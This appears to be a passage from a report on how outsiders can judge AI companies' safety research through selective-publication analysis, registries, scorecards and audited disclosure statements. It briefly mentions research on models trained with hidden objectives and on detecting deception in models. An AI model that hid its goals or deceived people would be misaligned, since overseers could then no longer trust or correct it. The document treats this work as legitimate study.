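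They also explain that if a company has studied how its product might be unsafe, and the product later causes an accident, a court may be more likely to find the company negligent. Meta's lawyers were apparently worried about similar legal risks when they advised researchers to remove or redesign their work.

Companies want to develop safety evaluations that regulators will accept, and they may prefer to design these themselves. They would benefit from a test that looks rigorous but is easy to pass, so outsiders have a reason to fund this research even though companies already do a lot of it.

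The analysis is based on judgement rather than data, and it leaves out the values of a company's staff and leaders, which can matter a great deal. Incentives are therefore a better guide to what the industry will neglect than to what any one company will do. Anthropic, for example, pioneered the study of deliberately misaligned models despite the weak commercial case. In 2025 its researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged other teams to find it.

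### How selective publication changes the record

Selective publication means releasing some results and withholding others because of what they show. It can distort the record even if every published paper is honest. Suppose a company runs 100 studies of its models. Half have favourable results, such as a test that finds no bias, and half have unfavourable ones. It publishes 90% of the favourable studies and 30% of the unfavourable ones.

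| | Carried out | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Unfavourable | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Of the 60 published papers, 75% are favourable, although only half of the original studies were. A different company might carry out 100 studies, of which 75 were favourable, and publish 60% of each kind. It would also have 45 favourable papers and 15 unfavourable ones, so even a careful reader of the papers could not tell the two companies apart.

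Editing makes the distortion worse. If the first company's reviewers softened five of the 15 unfavourable papers enough that readers took them as favourable, the favourable share would rise to 83%. Counting the papers would not reveal the change, because their number would stay the same.

Nobody outside the companies knows what share of their safety and fairness research they publish. Some pressures favor publishing unflattering results, because researchers can build their reputations by discovering a serious flaw. Companies do publish some of these results, such as OpenAI's on social bias in InstructGPT, but a few such papers don't show how often companies withhold similar findings.

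### Whether silence means bad news

If companies prefer to publish good news, readers might reasonably treat silence as a sign of bad news. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made a version of this argument in 1981, for sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods.

Suppose five companies test their models for safety and score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is the safest. Each can publish its true score or say nothing. If all five say nothing, readers assume that each has the average score of 3, so the companies that scored 4 and 5 would gain by publishing. Once they do, readers know that the silent companies scored 1, 2 or 3, which is an average of 2, so the company that scored 3 now gains by publishing too. The two companies still silent have an average of 1.5, so the one that scored 2 also publishes. The company that scored 1 has no reason to publish,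 but readers can work out its score anyway.

Readers can reliably infer a bad result from a company's silence only if they know the company has a result, and often they do not. Suppose 50 of 100 companies have tested for a certain danger, and the 25 with good results publish them. Of the 75 companies that publish nothing, 25 are hiding bad results and 50 never ran the test. A reader who assumes that a silent company is hiding a bad result will therefore be wrong two times out of three. Not running the test may also be a failing, but it is different from hiding a bad result.

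Publishing must also do companies very little harm. Suppose each of the five companies would lose the equivalent of 1.25 points by publishing, because rivals learn something useful. The companies with 4 and 5 points still publish. The company with 3 would end up with 1.75, which is worse than the average of 2 that readers assign to silent companies, so it doesn't publish, and readers think it less safe than it is. Ding's model of safety warnings suggests that the harm may be greatest for the most advanced laboratories.

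The argument also assumes that companies cannot lie, though a company with poor results could claim good ones. Outsiders can check a published test if they have access to the model, but they can rarely check a statement about spending or staff.

Safety findings are also hard to interpret. A team that looks carefully for deception in its models will find more of it than a team that barely looks. If readers treat each discovery as evidence of a dangerous product, the company with the better researchers will seem to have the more dangerous product. It may then publish less or give the team easier questions.

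Outsiders can infer the most from a company's silence when they know that a particular result exists. If a company has published results from the same bias test for its last five models and omits them for the sixth, readers have good reason to suspect a poor score. A blank answer to a survey question about safety staff is weaker evidence, because the company may be protecting its plans or may never have counted those staff.

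### Registers and counts of withheld papers

To limit selective publication, leading medical journals have since 2005 generally refused to publish a clinical trial unless its researchers registered it before enrolling patients. If AI companies registered their safety studies this way, the company in the earlier example would have 100 entries and 60 papers, and outsiders could ask about the other 40. A good entry would also list the study's main questions, so that readers could see if the company later dropped the ones about emotional harm.

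Registration suits some kinds of research better than others. A company could easily register a planned comparison of how its model treats men and women. Much interpretability research is harder to register because it is exploratory, and researchers may not know what they are looking for until they find it. Entries could also reveal a company's plans to its rivals. An independent body could deal with that by keeping each entry sealed for a year or two, then publishing it unless the company could show that the subject was still dangerous.

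A simpler remedy would be for companies to publish how many papers went through review each year, and how many they released, changed, delayed or refused. In the earlier example, a reader who learned that the company had withheld 40 papers could calculate that the favourable share of all its studies was between 45%, if every withheld study was unfavourable, and 85%, if every one was favourable. This range is wide, but readers who saw it would know not to rely on the 75% in the public record. The company could narrow it by reporting how many of the withheld papers were unfavourable, and how many it withheld for security, privacy or competitive reasons.

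Companies could manipulate these counts by refusing studies at the planning stage, before there is a paper to review. The figures would therefore need to include rejected proposals, and someone independent would need to check them against internal records. Meta's settlement provides for an auditor with access to staff, systems and internal documents, but the auditor will check the changes Meta promised to make for teenagers, not its treatment of research. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), the auditor will not see data protected by legal privilege, which may include lawyers' advice to researchers. JURIST also reports that the auditor will publish summaries, but the full reports will apparently stay confidential. One critic told Bansal and Hendrix that this would stop parents from judging the data for themselves.

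Research outside the company avoids internal review. Meta says it will establish an independent research foundation under the settlement and share data with it from users who consent, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. People who agree to share their data may differ from those who refuse, so the foundation's findings may not apply to everyone. But its researchers could study the harms that Meta's own staff say they had to leave out, as long as Meta can't control what the foundation publishes.

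None of these measures would make a company start a study that its lawyers fear. Legislators could reduce that fear by limiting the use of voluntary safety research in lawsuits, as US law already does for some of the information hospitals collect to learn from their mistakes. Companies might then investigate and publish more, but people they had harmed would lose some of their best evidence. The states suing Meta, for example, might not have been able to use much of the research on which they built their case.

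## Comparing companies and checking their reports

Few people have time to read nine AI companies' papers, accounts and questionnaires, so many rely on a scorecard, an outside rating that turns disclosures into grades or points. The main scorecards cover many useful topics, but none measures how much a company invests in safety or fairness research. Outsiders would need standardized, independently checked figures to compare that investment across companies.

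### From evidence to a grade

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for summer 2026 rates nine companies on 37 indicators grouped into six domains. The Institute's staff collected public documents, test results and news reports up to 3 June 2026, and added answers from the five companies that returned its survey. They sorted this evidence into grading sheets, which they sent to seven outside experts on AI research and policy.

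The experts gave each company a letter grade in each domain that matched their expertise. The Institute converted the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains. Every domain therefore counts equally, but the experts decide how much each indicator matters within a domain.

Reviewers who agree on the facts can still give a company different grades if they weight the indicators differently. Suppose a domain has four indicators, and a company deserves an A (4.0) for its published research and an F (0) for the other three. A reviewer who weights all four equally gives the company 1.0, a D, while one who counts research for half gives it 2.0, a C.

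Only two of the 37 indicators are mainly about safety research. One covers what a company publishes and the other how it supports outside researchers. Both belong to the Existential Safety domain, along with the company's strategy for extreme risks and its controls on models that its own staff use. If the domains were weighted equally, and so were the indicators within each domain, these two would make up a twelfth of the overall grade. No indicator is about fairness research, though some tests in the Current Harms domain measure how fairly a model behaves.

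The Existential Safety grade is a poor measure of research output. By the Institute's count, Meta had published nine pieces of safety research and DeepSeek none, yet both received an F. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the best grade, a D+. The reviewers may well have been right, because they were judging whether companies are ready to control systems more capable than people, and a company can publish many papers without being ready. Readers interested in a company's research will learn more from the grading sheets than from the grade.

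The overall letters also hide how close some companies are to a different grade. The published scores imply that the Institute rounds down.

| Company | Score | Grade | Score needed for the next grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 2.7 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 2.3 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 1.7 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | 1.0 |
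| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 0.7 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.7 |

OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, missing a C+ by only 0.02. If six reviewers graded a domain, changing one of their grades for OpenAI from a D to a C would have raised its overall score by about 0.03, enough to keep the C+. The Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too large to be the result of one reviewer's grades, but a difference of one grade between companies may mean very little.

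The Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also says that because companies choose what to disclose, it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor safety practice. A company may therefore get a low grade because it does little safety work or because it discloses too little of the work it does.

### The graders' own views

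The Institute is an advocacy group as well as a rater. According to Axios, it has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. In a statement published with the grades, reviewer David Krueger called companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" (Future of Life Institute). One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The Institute places this indicator under Information Sharing, although a company could disclose everything and still lose marks on it for opposing the ban.

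These views don't make the grades wrong. People who worry about a risk often know the most about it. The Institute also publishes its evidence and the companies' survey answers, so sceptical readers can grade the companies themselves. Their grades would probably be different, especially for Existential Safety.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly, because business customers can add the safety controls they need. The objection is reasonable for some indicators, since a developer has less control over a model once others can run it themselves. But it does not explain why Mistral had no safety publications in the Institute's count or did not answer the survey.

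### Scoring disclosure instead of safety

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies only on whether they disclose specific information, which avoids many disputes about what counts as safe. Its 100 indicators, each worth one point, cover how a company builds its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreed 89% of the time, and resolved disagreements by discussion.

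The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

A company can earn a point by disclosing that it doesn't do something. For instance, the researchers ask whether a company discloses how outsiders can get free credits to use its model. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, which reproduces the company's answers, shows that IBM received the point after answering that it gives credits to some academic and business partners but has no process for the general public. This makes sense in a transparency index, because a clear "no" is useful to readers. It also means that a company with no safety researchers could score well.

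None of the 100 indicators covers how much a company invests in safety or fairness research. Three come close, and IBM earned the point for each.

| Subject | What IBM disclosed | What readers learn about safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used by each team | 37% on data mixture, 17% on tuning settings, 16% on pre-training, 16% on post-training, 14% on other work | Nothing, because safety has no separate line |
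| Staff in each team | 26% of the model's staff work under the director of model safety | The size of the group, but not how much of its work is research |
| Cost of building the model | $10 million, divided among data, tuning, training and later experiments | Nothing, because safety has no separate line |

The researchers' sample answer for computing lists 15% for safety, but companies do not have to follow it. Requiring a safety line in the first two indicators would be a small change that would give readers figures most companies have never published.

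The staffing answer shows that a company can disclose the relative size of its safety group. Of the 13 companies, only IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer published an organisation chart that earned the point. All three sell mainly to businesses, whose buyers often ask suppliers detailed questions. IBM's 26% covers only the people who build and release its Granite models, so it isn't comparable with safety's share of all staff at another company.

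### Whether companies have become less transparent

The index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Much of that drop could come from a harder test, although Stanford HAI cites the averages as evidence that AI companies grew less transparent. Wan and colleagues rewrote the index for 2025. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and nine stayed the same. The researchers deliberately made some of the others stricter, and they scored four companies for the first time.

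Some of the decline is real. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). That comparison does not depend on the indicators, but the researchers contacted more companies in 2025.

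The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition of its index and added two, which makes its grades easier to compare over time. But reviewers can still raise their standards, and a stable list gives companies more time to learn which disclosures earn credit.

### How independent the scorecards are

A third scorecard, Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, assesses how well companies work to prevent catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute says it was last updated in September 2025, so it is best read as a historical record. The Institute built on Stein-Perlman's list of safety papers and, for the Safety Frameworks domain, also used indicators and evidence from another rater, the nonprofit SaferAI.

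Sharing evidence saves work, but it makes agreement between scorecards weaker confirmation than it appears. If Stein-Perlman had missed a company's safety papers, the Institute might have missed them too. Disagreement can be more informative. DeepSeek scored higher than Alibaba on transparency, 32 points to 26, but lower on the Institute's safety index. DeepSeek's detailed technical papers about its models earned it points for transparency but did little to persuade the Institute's reviewers that it was managing extreme risks.

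### Obstacles to comparison

Many AI developers belong to larger groups, so a comparison depends on which parts of the group are counted. The Future of Life Institute grades Google DeepMind, Wan and colleagues grade Google, and investors receive accounts for the parent company, Alphabet. Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million of its $2 billion research budget on safety, and its parent spends $40 billion on research of all kinds. The safety spending is 5% of the laboratory's budget but 0.25% of the group's total. Using the group's total would be unfair to the laboratory, but using the laboratory's budget would leave out safety researchers elsewhere in the group.

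Language and law also affect what companies publish. A Chinese-speaking member of Wan and colleagues' team read the documents that DeepSeek and Alibaba had not published in English. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, because reviewers used to American and European companies might expect voluntary policies and overlook legal duties. The institute says the ratings of Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai still largely reflect the rules they operate under. These ratings are therefore weaker evidence of what the companies would do by choice.

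Raters must also decide what to do about companies that don't take part. Ten of the 23 companies that Wan and colleagues contacted do not appear in the index. One said it was not an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency did not suit a company selling to businesses, and a third said its staff were too busy. The researchers considered six other companies too important to leave out, so they searched for the information themselves.

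Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* combined figures from two papers to calculate that training took about 2.8 million chip-hours over 67 days, and gave DeepSeek a point for disclosing the duration. It gave no point for the amount of computing, although it noted that readers could estimate this from the published chip-hours. Both decisions are defensible, but another rater could have decided either one differently.

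When a company doesn't provide information itself, its score also depends on how well others search for that information. Wan and colleagues searched for information about the six companies and had an AI agent do the same. For each company, the agent found more relevant information on an average of 13 indicators, and the researchers found more on eight. The researchers still had to check the agent's findings, because some only looked relevant. All 13 companies then saw their draft scores and could respond, and scores rose by an average of almost ten points. A company that doesn't respond may therefore look less transparent than it is.

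### Two companies, several rankings

Two companies can be hard to rank even if both answer every question truthfully and define safety research the same way. Suppose Company L spends $240 million of its $6 billion research budget on safety. It has 1,500 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in research, including 120 in safety research, and publishes 36 safety papers a year. Company S spends $60 million of its $1 billion research budget on safety. It has 1,000 research FTEs, including 50 in safety research, and publishes 20 safety papers a year.

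| Measure | Company L | Company S | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on safety research | $240 million | $60 million | L |
| Safety's share of research spending | 4% | 6% | S |
| Safety's share of research staff | 8% | 5% | L |
| Spending per safety FTE | $2 million | $1.2 million | L |
| Safety papers | 36 | 20 | L |
| Safety papers per safety FTE | 0.3 | 0.4 | S |

Each company could accurately claim in a press release to lead the other, Company L by citing its staff and Company S by citing its budget.

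Company L spends an average of $4 million per research FTE, mostly on computing, but only $2 million per safety FTE. Company S spends an average of $1 million per research FTE and $1.2 million per safety FTE. Safety therefore makes up twice as large a share of Company L's research staff as of its research spending, a gap that outsiders can see only if they have both percentages. Company L may be giving its safety team too little computing, or the team may be doing theoretical work that needs little.

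Total effort is the best measure for judging which company might solve a problem that benefits everyone, and Company L's is larger. Shares of spending and staff are more useful for judging what each company is willing to give up. Papers per FTE is the least useful figure in the table, because a team can raise it by splitting one study into three papers.

### A minimum comparable statement

Companies could make such comparisons possible by publishing a short annual statement with seven items. The table shows how Company S might complete one.

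| Item | Company S's answer |
|---|---|
| Definition | Research mainly intended to prevent misuse, accidents or misalignment. Excludes human feedback and the monitoring of products on sale. Fairness research cost a further $8 million |
| Boundary | The company and all its subsidiaries, but not grants to outsiders |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2026 |
| Denominator | $1 billion of research spending and 1,000 research FTEs |
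| Shared costs | Computing divided by chip-hours, and rent by headcount |
| Outputs | Links to 20 papers and two datasets. Four other papers withheld, three for security and one for commercial reasons |
| Changes since last year | The definition now includes research on preventing model theft. On this basis, last year's spending was $50 million, not the $45 million first reported |

The last item prevents a common mistake. A reader who compared this year's $60 million with the original $45 million would think spending had grown by a third, but it grew by 20% using the same definition for both years.

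Companies would not need to agree on one definition of safety research yet if they said what their figures included. For example, if Company L reported that its $240 million included $100 million of human feedback, a reader could subtract it and find that safety's share fell from 4% to 2.3%. Ideally, every company would report extreme risks, human feedback and fairness on separate lines, so that readers could add up the ones they considered relevant.

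IBM has shown that some of this is practical. In the transparency report on its Granite models, it calculated costs at $2.25 per chip-hour. For work that benefited several models, such as preparing data, IBM charged one model a share equal to its share of the hours spent on final pre-training. Readers can check part of the result, because the final run took 832,102 chip-hours, which comes to about $1.9 million at that price, close to the $2 million that IBM reported.

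Writer gave a much shorter answer. It reported spending $7–8 million on its model, including about $6 million for computing and $1.5 million for research and development. Wan and colleagues conclude that data accounted for 40% of IBM's costs and none of Writer's, but Writer may have included data preparation in one of its two categories. If the companies had used the same categories, readers could tell whether their spending really differed that much.

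### How an auditor would test it

A clear statement can still be false, so an AI company could pay for assurance, an independent check that a reported figure follows stated rules and matches the company's records. Outside firms already do this for sustainability reports, which cover carbon emissions and other figures that do not come from ordinary accounts. EU law requires this check for some large companies.

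An auditor can give a company's report either limited or reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, the auditor mostly questions staff and looks for figures that seem odd, then reports whether anything suggested a serious error. For reasonable assurance, the auditor tests far more of the records and gives an opinion that the figures are right in all important respects. Limited assurance costs less but finds fewer errors, though it would still give readers more assurance than they have now.

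An auditor checking Company S would start with its definition of safety research. If two specialists sorting the same projects often disagreed about which ones met it, the definition would be too vague to audit. The auditor would then choose some projects, compare their reported costs with payroll records and computing logs, and ask the researchers what they had worked on. To find missing papers, the auditor could pick papers from the company's internal review records, rather than from the published list, and check that the statement listed each one as published or withheld.

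Suppose the auditor examines projects worth $20 million of the $60 million and finds that $2 million was spent on ordinary product work. If the rest contains errors at the same rate, the total is overstated by $6 million, and safety's share of research spending is 5.4% instead of 6%. If the auditor had decided beforehand that an error of more than $3 million would mislead readers, it would ask the company to correct the figure and would disclose the error publicly if the company refused.

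The comparison with sustainability reports has limits. Emissions have a physical unit and widely used calculation rules, but there are no similar agreed rules for safety research. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own definition of safety research even if that definition is far too broad. Assurance also would not show whether the research was good. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The Future of Life Institute now asks companies about their financial, governance and commercial ties to outside evaluators, and an assurance report should disclose the same kinds of ties between the company and its auditor.

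AI companies sometimes let auditors see confidential material without publishing it. IBM, for example, gave an outside firm, Schellman, access to its training data as part of an audit against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. Certification to this standard shows that a company has suitable procedures, but does not confirm any figure for research.

### Whether disclosure changes conduct

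A scorecard can change what companies disclose. In 2024, when companies first prepared their own reports for the transparency index, they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some set up internal procedures for doing so. Disclosure about protecting models from theft also improved. Wan and colleagues note that 11 of the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments had published nothing on this by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed their security measures, in some cases because the researchers had asked.

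Evidence that companies change their behavior in response is much weaker. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He is well placed to hear about such discussions, but he has an interest in the survey's success, and the discussions may not change what companies do.

The Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near certain danger thresholds, even though they knew it was grading them. They might have retreated further without the grades, but nobody can observe that. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework. But several companies updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the US and EU, so the law may explain the improvement better than the scorecard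 does.

Studies of other industries show that disclosure can change conduct. From 2010, US law required companies that own mines to include safety violations in their financial reports, although the information was already on a government website. Hans Christensen and three colleagues found in 2017 that violations and injuries at these companies' mines fell by more than a tenth compared with mines the rule did not cover. Investors may have noticed the records for the first time, or managers may have expected investors to notice them. This suggests that safety figures could have more effect in an AI company's annual report than on a web page that few investors visit.

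Disclosure can also do harm. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery patients. David Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that surgeons and hospitals responded partly by choosing healthier patients, and that sicker patients had worse outcomes. An AI company that published how often its models failed safety tests might likewise choose easier tests.

Some apparent successes of disclosure do not hold up when researchers re-examine them. Los Angeles began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998, and a well-known study credited the grades with a fall in food poisoning. Daniel Ho, a law professor who now sits on the transparency index's advisory board, and two colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2019. They attributed the fall to the end of an unrelated salmonella outbreak.

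Mine injuries and food poisoning are results that officials can count, whereas spending on safety research is only an input. The mining study therefore gives some reason to think that disclosure can work in general, but it is weak evidence that publishing research budgets would reduce the risks of AI.

### Cost, gaming and secrets

Companies could object that more reporting would take time away from safety work. They get four to six weeks to answer the transparency index's 100 questions, and one company declined because its team was too busy. The seven-item statement would be shorter, but a company that had never recorded which projects were about safety would need to start doing so. The burden would be heaviest for small developers, so it would make sense to begin with companies that spend, for example, more than $500 million a year on research. At that size, a few staff and an auditor's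 fee would be a tiny part of the budget. Smaller companies could publish the definition and list of outputs without an audit.

Gaming is harder to prevent, because companies learn what earns points and may concentrate on that. Raters can change the questions, as Wan and colleagues did, but then it is unclear whether a lower score reflects worse conduct or a harder test. Raters could keep a fixed core of perhaps 30 indicators to track trends and change the others in each edition. An auditor for the annual statement would make it riskier for companies to relabel product work as safety research.

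Companies also argue that disclosure could help attackers or competitors, which is sometimes true but less convincing as a general excuse. Anthropic and Google both disclosed enough about how they prevent model theft to earn the point, even though they cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues believe companies can provide the level of detail the researchers ask for with little or no loss of security.

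The researchers also award a point when a company explains why it cannot disclose something. IBM, for example, received the point for saying that its contract with one data supplier prohibited it from disclosing what it paid. A company completing the annual statement could likewise leave an item blank and give the reason. The auditor could check the total against the full list of projects, while the public saw only a rounded figure.
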